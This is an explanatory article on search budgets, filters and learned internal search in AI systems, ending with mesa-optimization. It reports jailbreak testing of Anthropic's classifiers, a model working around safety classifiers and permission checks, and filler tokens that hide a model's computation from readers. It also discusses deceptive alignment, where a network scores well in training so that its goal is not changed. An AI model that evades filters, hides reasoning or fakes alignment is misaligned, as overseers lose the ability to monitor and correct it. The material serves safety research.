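| 100,000,000 | No information | 1 (no information) |

So a filter with a 1% miss rate lets designers search a hundred times harder at the same worst-case risk. As before, the budget has to cover the system's whole period of use. If the system does a thousand tasks and considers 1,000 candidates for each, the total risk is at most 1 in 100.

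Without a cap on N, the filter's measured miss rate doesn't guarantee a safe output. Among 100 million candidates, about 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks about 99 of them. If harmful plans score highest, the system outputs the one the filter missed, even though the filter's miss rate on the source's plans is still 1%.

Designers could run the filter only on the top-scoring candidate and have the system return nothing if the filter blocks it. If the filter's misses were independent of the scores, the risk would stay at or below 1% however large N was. Designers can't safely assume this, though, because a plan that fools the scorer may fool the filter for the same reason.

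Many systems keep generating outputs until one passes a check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies this for computer programs, with a set of tests as the filter. If each attempt has a 50% chance of producing a correct program and a 1% chance of producing a wrong one that passes the tests, the first program to pass is wrong about 2% of the time, however many attempts the system may make. On a harder problem, where only 1 attempt in 1,000 produces a correct program and the 1% chance is unchanged, the first to pass is wrong 91% of the time. Extra attempts mostly add answers to hard problems, so the added answers are the least reliable.

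To measure the effect, they generated 200 programs per problem with each of several models, used a benchmark's standard tests as the filter, and checked the results against a much larger set of hidden tests. A correct program earned one point, and a wrong program that passed the standard tests lost between zero and eight. Even when the score ignored the computation used, the best number of attempts was often below 10. When a wrong program lost more points than a correct one earned, the best number could be zero. Weaker models also wrote more wrong programs that passed the standard tests, so for some of them no number of attempts could match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

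### A faulty safety check on a robot arm

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined best-of-N with a safety check in the robot experiment mentioned earlier. The policy is π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It controls a simulated robot arm that must handle objects correctly without touching obstacles or human hands.

Each decision works as follows:

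1. The policy proposes N short sequences of movements, with N between 1 and 75.
2. A verifier, which is a physics simulator, predicts what each one would do over the next five control steps.
3. The verifier scores each prediction for safety and for progress on the task, with equal weight.
4. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest total and then decides again.

Khattar and colleagues gave the verifier one of three errors. One randomly shifted the object positions it used, typically by 10 centimeters in each direction. The other two made it predict a weaker or stronger response to commands than the arm actually gave. The errors affected only the verifier's predictions, and the simulation the robot moved in was accurate. The table covers 60 task cases with ten runs each, and the results for the faulty verifier are averages over the three errors.

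| | One candidate | 75 candidates, faulty verifier | 75 candidates, perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the task safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Broke a safety rule | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

The search more than halved the violations when the verifier was perfect. With a faulty verifier, both changes were small enough to be due to chance, so the search did no clear harm on average but lost most of its safety benefit. Even with the perfect verifier, 4.5% of runs had violations, partly because the verifier's scoring allowed good progress to outweigh a predicted violation. It also checked only five steps ahead, so a movement that looked safe could still lead to a violation later.

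The decline at high N appears in some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks near human hands, with a verifier that predicted too strong a response, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a task with a banana, where the verifier predicted too weak a response, violations rose from 40% at 5 candidates to 80% at 50.

#### Making safety come first

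These runs used a weighted score, so the verifier didn't act as a true filter. Khattar and colleagues also applied a strict rule to saved decisions from 400 runs with position errors. The rule discards every candidate with a predicted violation, then picks the remaining one that makes the most progress. Any unsafe choice under this rule is one the verifier missed. The number of such choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

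The bound Npm allows a fifteenfold increase over that range, but missed choices rose by a factor of only 1.7. The bound assumes that the scorer always ranks harmful candidates missed by the filter above the others, but this scorer evidently favored them only somewhat. Part of the increase may also come from decisions where the smaller search found no acceptable option. With 5 candidates, the filter rejected every option at 268 decisions, which the count leaves out, while with 75 candidates at least one option always passed. In a dangerous situation, a small search budget can thus leave the robot with no acceptable move, while a large one can find a move that the filter wrongly accepts. Stopping isn't necessarily safe either, and the study didn't test it.

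#### Softer selection and recalibration

Soft best-of-N, the randomized version of best-of-N, recovered some of the loss at 75 candidates. The table gives the best of the four strengths for each error.

| Verifier's error | Safe completion, top score → soft | Violations, top score → soft |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |
| Expects too weak a response | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
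| Expects too strong a response | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |

Each figure comes from 600 runs, so differences of this size could partly be luck, especially after picking the best of four settings. No single strength worked best for both measures under every error, and the softest selection lost most of the gain from searching.

The other repair was to recalibrate the weights on safety and progress, using the accurate simulator to see which weights would have chosen better movements. In the hardest tasks near human hands, the robot then finished safely in 43 of 50 runs, up from 34 with soft selection and the original weights. Across all the tasks not used for calibration, results barely improved for the verifier that overestimated the response and got worse for the one that underestimated it. For the latter, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8% and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%.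 With position errors, the calibration set the safety weight to zero, and violations rose slightly. A designer with only the faulty verifier couldn't do this calibration.

The study covers one policy in simulation, with errors that the researchers designed. Results for individual tasks, such as the banana task, rest on ten runs per setting, and the researchers chose the examples of decline after seeing the results. When they extended the test near human hands to 18 runs per task, the decline remained (77% to 64%), but a similar pattern in an obstacle-avoidance group weakened. The pooled results and the count of missed choices are therefore better evidence than the most dramatic examples.

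### Filters in deployed language models

Since 2025, Anthropic has published detailed tests of the filters on its Claude models. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that read both the user's request and the model's answer. They are trained on many artificial conversations, which another model generates from a written list of permitted and prohibited content. They are mainly meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

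In an automated test with 10,000 attempts to obtain prohibited answers, 86% succeeded against the model without filters and 4.4% against the model with them. The filters increased the computation required by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. In a public challenge, 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight prohibited questions. Four succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works across the questions.

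In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a version of the first-generation system with three successors. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that gets more than five of eight prohibited answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious failures per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
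|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then an expensive one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an expensive filter | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Running the compute-intensive filter only on suspicious exchanges saves compute. In the last system, a probe first checks every exchange. The probe applies a simple formula to activations the language model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. During December 2025, it sent about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic to the compute-intensive filter, and the system then used a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

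The miss rate depends heavily on how two filters are combined. If both filters check every output and either can block it, a harmful output gets through only when both miss it. Two filters with independent 1% miss rates would then miss 0.01% together. In a two-stage system, the second filter, which takes more compute, checks only the outputs that the first one flags, so the same two filters would miss about 2%. The first stage therefore has to be very sensitive. It can raise many false alarms, since they only lead to a second check. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores agreed less with the external filter's than two external filters' scores did with each other. This helps explain why averaging the probe with an external filter worked better than averaging two external filters.

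The last system's failure rate is based on a single failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would produce between three and four failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The testers' rewards and questions also changed between rounds. The last system is probably harder to defeat, but we can't tell from these counts by how much. Expert testers outside the main program found universal jailbreaks for the system with two external filters, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

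The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. But the first-generation system refused only 0.073% of traffic in the newer tests, and measured from there the drop is about a third. A 0.05% refusal rate still means 500 refusals per million requests. If one request in a million is dangerous, at least 499 of those refusals are false alarms.

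Filters that cover more subjects interrupt more people. When Fable 5 launched, its filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities triggered in just under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic. In those sessions, users got an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. The cybersecurity filter on its successor, Fable 5.1, caught every harmful example in its coverage test, but Anthropic still doesn't expect it to be perfectly robust.

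A developer can cap the number of candidates a model draws, but a user whose request fails can try again, and each new attempt raises the chance that one succeeds. When OpenAI tests how well GPT-6 Astra resists attack without filters, the model passes for a budget of n attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect before anyone can use them at scale, which in effect limits how much a user can search.

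The model itself may also look for a way past the filter. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks. These cases and some related behavior made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Even so, a miss rate measured on ordinary harmful outputs doesn't apply to outputs that a model has adapted to the filter.

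## Evidence that trained networks search internally

A search budget is measured by the number of candidates a system compares, but a trained network can produce a strong move or a good answer with hardly any candidates to count. Training can build the results of earlier searches into the network, so that it immediately gives the answer a search would have found. Researchers call this amortized search because developers run the searches once, during training, and spread that computation over every later use. A network may also learn to compare possible futures within its own computation.

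### Trading search for training

AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, shows how training absorbs a search:

1. A network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability.
2. A tree search uses those probabilities to decide which lines of play to explore, and usually ends up favoring better moves than the network did.
3. Training adjusts the network so that it gives those moves high probabilities straight away.
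4. The next search starts from the improved network and finds better moves still.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search this training replaces. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a 9×9 board, Jones varied the size of the search tree during play from 512 nodes down to one. Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold cut in compute during play with no loss of playing strength, until the search had shrunk to a single node. At that rate, and if each node takes the same compute to evaluate, about 34 times as much training compute makes up for cutting the search from 64 nodes to one.

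Jones had expected training to need much more compute than search for the same gain in strength. The likely reason it needs any extra compute is that a search during play has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position that might come up.

Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time. The win rate would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won, because the player with twice as many numbers would have a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. Better-trained networks therefore played as if they were choosing from a larger pool of strategies, as in best-of-N. Jones treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

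Amortized search also changes what a small N guarantees. If the imaginary source's one-in-a-million harmful plan always scores highest, best-of-1,000 outputs it about once in 1,000 tasks. If developers then train the source to imitate those outputs perfectly, it produces the harmful plan about once in 1,000 draws without any search. A second round of best-of-1,000 would then output that plan 63% of the time. The bound Np holds in both rounds, but training has raised p a thousandfold, so N measures only the selection since the last round of training.

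### Grandmaster chess without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried to put a chess engine's search into a single network. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, spend 50 milliseconds rating each legal move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion ratings. During play, the network rates each legal move once, and the program plays the highest-rated one.

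The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was much lower. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers.

| Player | Tree search during play | Lichess rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
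|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network only | No | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2620 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2713 | 99.8% |

Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons why the network was rated 2895 against humans but only 2299 against bots. People often resign in lost positions, while bots play on, and bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably. The two groups also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. The network is still weaker than the engine that taught it, and Leela gains about 400 points from searching, so training replaced much of the search in chess but not all of it.

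The network also had some help from Stockfish during play. In winning positions, it sometimes switched between different ways to win without finishing the game. So when its five best moves all looked more than 99% certain to win, the program checked with Stockfish and, if Stockfish agreed, let Stockfish choose among them. The program also compared the ratings of about 30 legal moves per turn, which is itself a small search. A budget that counted candidate moves would include those 30 but not the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish computation used to produce the training ratings.

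We can't tell from strong play alone what happens inside the network. It might work out future moves, or it might recognize positions in which a certain kind of move tends to succeed. For example, a player can learn to like the shape a knight makes when it attacks two pieces at once, without calculating anything. Small versions of the transformer generally played better with more layers, up to about 16. That would fit a step-by-step calculation through the layers, but extra layers help with many other things too.

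### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Researchers have two main ways to check for calculation. The first is probing, in which they train a small, simple model to read some fact, such as a future move, from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that fact, but the network may not use it. The second is intervention, in which researchers test whether the network uses the fact by changing particular activations and observing whether the output changes as expected.

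*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used both methods on a 109-million-parameter version of Leela's network, running without Leela's tree search. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for traces of a move on the square where the piece would land. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. They counted both sides' moves, so the first move is Leela's, the second the opponent's reply, and the third Leela's follow-up.

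One test used a slightly altered copy of each puzzle, for instance with a piece removed, in which Leela preferred a different move. The researchers copied the activations for a single square from the altered puzzle into the original. When they did this in a later layer for the square where the third move would land, the average effect would lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares not involved in the puzzle's main features would lower it only to about 37%. Leela's choice of first move therefore depends heavily on information stored at the third move's destination square.

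The researchers also traced how this information travels. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, here move it between squares. One head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the correct move's probability from 50% to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the paths of knights, bishops or rooks. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's square, the drop was at least that large in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Leela appears to compute what the piece could do after it arrives on that square.

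Finally, a probe identified the third move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The probe alone would be weak evidence, but the interventions show that Leela uses the information. The study deliberately used hard tactical puzzles, so its results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. It also followed only one line of play at a time, and Leela would have to compare several lines for its look-ahead to count as search.

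Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether Leela compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which it was about equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. Disrupting the square for one first move made Leela favor the other, but any method of choosing moves might produce that result. Disrupting the follow-up to one first move often had the same effect, which is stronger evidence because we would expect it if the follow-ups help Leela decide between the two lines.

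Cruz also found traces of the seventh move, Leela's fourth in the sequence, although the probe was much less accurate at that distance. The attention head that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from later moves. But the mechanisms varied with the pattern of squares involved and with whether the line ended in checkmate, and Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. There may be no sharp line between search and sophisticated pattern matching. The result matters for limiting search because Leela's choice depends on moves several turns away that no outside program generates or counts.

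### Planning in Sokoban

The evidence that networks compare plans is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning. Its designers gave it no search program and no model of how moves change the board. Its network updates its internal state three times before each move, and that state has a position for every square on the board.

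For each square, their probes read whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the examples the researchers show, several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they change when a promising route turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the routes predicted its later actions better, as we would expect if the agent were using the time to plan.

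To test whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route.

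| What the researchers redirected | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Random patterns, across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| A box's path | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

These results are hard to explain as damage to the network, because a damaged agent would more likely fail the level than complete it by a different route. The agent also began to benefit from extra waiting time at about the same point in training that the plans appeared.

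Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and identified much of the algorithm in the weights of another network with the same design. The network stores its state in 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. They found that 59 of these hold planned paths, typically for movement in a particular direction. The plans develop as follows:

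1. Boxes, targets and the agent activate a few neighboring squares in the path channels.
2. Learned weights extend each path one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They prefer to continue straight and turn when the way is blocked.
3. A wall or other obstacle produces a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases it, so that another path can take its place.
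4. If two routes for the same box remain, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain this difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3%. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights behind the suppression left both routes active. The researchers also found the main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different starting points.

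This is the clearest of these examples of learned internal search. The network outputs only one move at a time, but internally it holds several alternatives at once, discards bad ones, and chooses among the rest by a known mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe it as a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach an objective.

But Sokoban may be an unusually favorable case, because players who don't plan do badly and the network's layout matches the board square by square. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence in a network of a different design and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a typical agent in a typical environment would learn to plan.

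### When the network overrides its own solution

Even if a network searches, its output may not follow the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at what move Leela would play if it stopped after each layer. They switched off the contributions of all later layers and fed what remained into the part of the network that chooses moves. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, a middle or late layer favored the winning move but the complete network played something else.

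Forgotten puzzles are fairly common. Selection rules almost the same as those of Jenner and colleagues yielded 8,648 of them, alongside 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela replaced the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3% of them.

Look-ahead still seems to work in these positions. The square for the third move has an unusually large influence, as it does in solved puzzles, and a probe can identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Leela has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of cases, that output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose.

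Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favor safe play too strongly. They used ordinary positions, not puzzles, to find a change in the activations that would make Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats, then added that change in a late layer. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which had been used to choose the adjustment. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

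Part of that recovery may not come from look-ahead. A change that makes Leela more aggressive should help in puzzles whose answers are mostly sacrifices, even if no layer had found the answer. In the general set, Leela with the same change solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones. The difference suggests that many of the forgotten solutions were already available.

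The training objective doesn't explain the overrides either. The researchers tested the forgotten puzzles with the search that supplies Leela's training targets, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. Leela apparently learned a preference that is sensible in most games and also applies it in positions where it does harm.

This weakens the claim that finding a search inside a network tells us what the network will do, but not the claim that the search exists. If anything, it means that behavioral tests can underestimate what a network can do, because a fairly small change to its activations, or perhaps an unusual situation, could bring out solutions it normally suppresses.

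### Language models that answer without written reasoning

Researchers test how much a language model can do without written reasoning by making it answer immediately. These tests measure how hard a question the model can handle, but they don't show whether it compared several possibilities, followed one chain of steps or recalled something similar from its training.

The broadest measurement comes from *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning). They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. For each model they estimated a time horizon, which is how long a person typically needs for a question that the model gets right half the time.

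GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Horizons doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. A second measure of a question's difficulty was the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve it. GPT-5.5 could answer about half of the questions that took o3-mini 1,500 tokens, and horizons measured this way doubled every 437 days.

Some of the human times come from existing data or small trials, but Claude Opus 4.7 estimated them for the remaining benchmarks. The trend was similar for the questions with measured times alone. Some questions test recall, which would make the horizon overstate the models' reasoning. On the other hand, reasoning models may do badly simply because they aren't used to answering immediately.

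Ward and colleagues think three minutes could be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough to plan a long deception. If the trend continues, the figure would reach about 25 minutes by 2030, which they expect would leave much more room for such plans.

GPT-6 Astra may have passed that point. Early indications are that its horizon without written reasoning is about 30 minutes. In September 2026, an informal test compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts, with no reasoning tokens on any attempt. One group of questions followed a chain from a river to the capital city on it, then to an airport serving that city, the inventor the airport is named after, and the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Each question asked for the element,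 and the tester could add steps one at a time by starting earlier in the chain.

| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The capital | 100% | 30% |
| The river | 70% | 0% |
| Another city on the river | 62% | 4% |
| A scientist born in that city | 20% | 0% |

Each result comes from only 20 or 50 attempts, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, since the tester had just made up many of the questions. It can evidently carry out more steps in sequence than Sol without writing them down. This may be because it passes information through the same layers more than once, which would give it several chances to look up a fact.

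These results also show how rough the 30-minute figure is. Someone who knew all the facts could answer even the longest version in under two minutes, yet Astra got it right only a fifth of the time. A horizon based mainly on competition mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to how many separate facts a model can combine.

### Meaningless tokens

Models can also benefit from text that contains no reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) inserted filler, such as a list of animals or the Fibonacci numbers, between a question and its answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it couldn't contain anything about the solution. They tested 13 models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code. Accuracy rose by as much as 13 percentage points.

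The effect varied by task and prompt. With Qwen3-235B, an open model, every kind of filler helped with counting variables, but none helped with arithmetic. In multiplication, the kinds that did the most harm with no worked examples in the prompt gave the best results with five or ten.

Extra time to compute can't fully explain why the filler helps. In one multiplication test without worked examples, the filler still helped after the researchers prevented its activations from drawing on the question. Those activations couldn't have held any computation specific to the question, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. On the variable-counting task, however, a probe could read the correct answer more accurately from activations over helpful filler than over less helpful filler. This result fits hidden computation better,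 although the model may not have used the information the probe found.

With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden rule about remainders while doing its main task as accurately as before. A person reading the output would have found no trace of this work. Baherwani and colleagues don't claim that this would get past a monitor in a realistic case of misbehavior, and their attempts to train Qwen3-235B to benefit more from filler didn't produce a lasting gain.

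### How far ahead language models plan

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found little sign that language models plan all of their written reasoning before they begin it. They trained probes to predict the final answer from a model's activations at each point in its reasoning, on 12 kinds of task. They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on the tasks.

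In one task, the model counts how often a digit appears in a list and decides whether the total is odd or even. The probe did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, and then its accuracy rose above 90%. In another, the model decides whether a chain of links connects two points, and the probe could predict the answer only once the model had written out the complete path or loop. On easier tasks, such as general knowledge questions, the probe could sometimes roughly predict the answer near the start. Xu and colleagues interpret this early signal as a first impression based on familiar patterns, because the prediction became stable only near the end.

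The odd-or-even task is a harsh test of planning because one more digit can reverse the answer, so there is nothing useful to know about it in advance, and a model that counts step by step doesn't need a plan. The linked-points task is more convincing, since a planner would benefit from finding the path first. A failed probe is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information might be present in a form the probe can't detect. Both models are also much smaller than GPT-6 Astra. Still, without written reasoning the models did little better than chance on both tasks, which supports the view that they do most of this work in their written reasoning.

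That would make language models quite different from the Sokoban networks, which can compute only in their activations. It is also consistent with how much more models achieve when they can write. In November 2026, the evaluation organization METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This is 540 times GPT-5.5's three minutes and 54 times the early estimate for Astra.

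The tasks are too different for either ratio to measure how much reasoning is hidden. METR's are largely software tasks, in which agents can run code, check the results and correct mistakes over many steps, while most of the questions in the other study have short answers. The growth rates are somewhat easier to compare. An earlier study of software tasks found that horizons with written reasoning doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as horizons without it. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from reasoning that models write down. For the models they tested, a limit on written reasoning would therefore remove most of the recent gains but leave a hidden ability that was doubling about once a year.

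## Which limits hold when the search happens inside the network

The Sokoban networks choose between routes that no outside program generated or scored, so a cap on how many candidates an outside program can consider doesn't affect that choice. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a network like this, and whether it would search for what its designers wanted.

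"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. When a trained network is an optimizer, the term mesa-optimizer refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. The objective its search uses is called the mesa-objective, or inner goal.

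### Why training might favor search

Training can tune a network's ready-made responses, or it can build a procedure that works out a response when the network needs one. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in a toy model with N kinds of situation, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. If it spends f(x) bits on building an inner search that contributes x bits in every situation, the total for each situation is

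$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

The paper leaves f open. If we take P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², the best split depends heavily on N.

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation from tuned responses | Bits per situation from inner search | Share from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Training has to divide its tuning among all the situations a system faces, while a single search procedure works in all of them. Mesa-optimizers should therefore be more likely when one system is trained on varied tasks and less likely when many narrow systems are trained instead. But the effect is smaller than the model predicts, because real situations overlap and a response tuned for one often helps in another.

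Search can also be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A program that solves mazes is shorter than a list of every turn through a huge maze. A training process biased toward short programs might therefore produce a general maze solver even if the training data contains only one maze.

Skeptics doubt that real training has this preference. Designers fix a network's size and its computation per output before gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts it. Any computation the network uses to compare plans is then unavailable for better habits. Skeptics therefore expect networks to learn to search mainly where there are few shortcuts, as in randomly generated mazes. Hubinger and colleagues partly agree, since they expect training to favor tuned habits over search when developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it.

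The Sokoban results don't settle this, because Sokoban is close to the exception the skeptics themselves made. It's still an open question how often training leads language models to search internally, since they face much more varied tasks but can also reason in writing.

### Strong search and wrong goals

A search inside the network can cause trouble even if its objective is exactly the one the designers scored, because they may think they have deployed a weak search when the network is already running a strong one.

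The inner goal may also differ from the training score, because training selects networks for their outputs, not directly for what they search for. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so seeking doors and seeking red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to seek red things would competently navigate to the wrong objects.

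A wrong goal can take less computation to pursue than the right one. If evolution had given people the single goal of spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Because stubbing a toe hurts, the child learns to avoid it without that calculation. Training may similarly produce a network with a goal that is easy to pursue and usually raises the score.

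Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment. A network whose goal differs from the training objective might score well during training because doing so helps it achieve that goal later, for instance by keeping training from changing the goal. It could then behave differently once it infers that training is over.

The Sokoban networks plan for the game's own goal of getting boxes onto targets, so they aren't examples of a wrong goal. A network doesn't need to search to have a wrong goal. One with a simple habit of walking toward red things would also fail in the maze with blue doors, although a network that plans could pursue red things around more obstacles.

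### Limits that an outer program enforces

A program outside the network enforces some limits by drawing the candidates or blocking outputs every time the system acts. The bounds these limits give are theorems about the network's outputs, so they hold whatever the network computes internally. However, the bounds depend on probabilities that someone has to measure, and search inside the network can make those measurements misleading.

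A search budget counts calls to the network, not the comparisons within a call. If the network internally draws k plans per call, compares them on the same score and outputs the best, best-of-N becomes best-of-kN. The harm bound, Np, still holds if p is the rate of harmful plans among those the network outputs after its internal search, but designers can no longer tell from N how much search took place.

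An inner goal can also concentrate harm in particular situations. Suppose a network always proposes a harmful plan in one situation in a million and never elsewhere. Its average rate of harmful plans matches that of the imaginary source. For that source, cutting N from 1,000 to 1 lowers the worst-case risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. For this network, the risk is 1 in a million either way, because every candidate in the bad situation is harmful. The budget therefore doesn't reduce the risk, which will rise if the bad situation becomes common after deployment.

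A tight search budget during training might encourage the network to learn its own inner search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building an explicit search into a system, such as the tree search in AlphaZero, leaves the network with less to gain from learning one. If that's right, removing the outer search could move some of the search into the network, where it is harder to measure. This is a conjecture and doesn't justify preferring unlimited outer search.

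The 1/q bound for quantilizers holds for any base distribution, including one that comes from a searching network, but in that case it may guarantee very little. Suppose people would choose a harmful plan once in a million times, and designers train a network to imitate them. In an unfamiliar situation, the network's own search gives that plan a probability of 5%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could then choose the plan half the time, although the designers expected it to do so at most once in 100,000 times. Training a network to imitate people may make this problem more likely. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people often act as optimizers, so a network that predicts them well may have to represent optimization, and could reuse the same computations to make its own choices.

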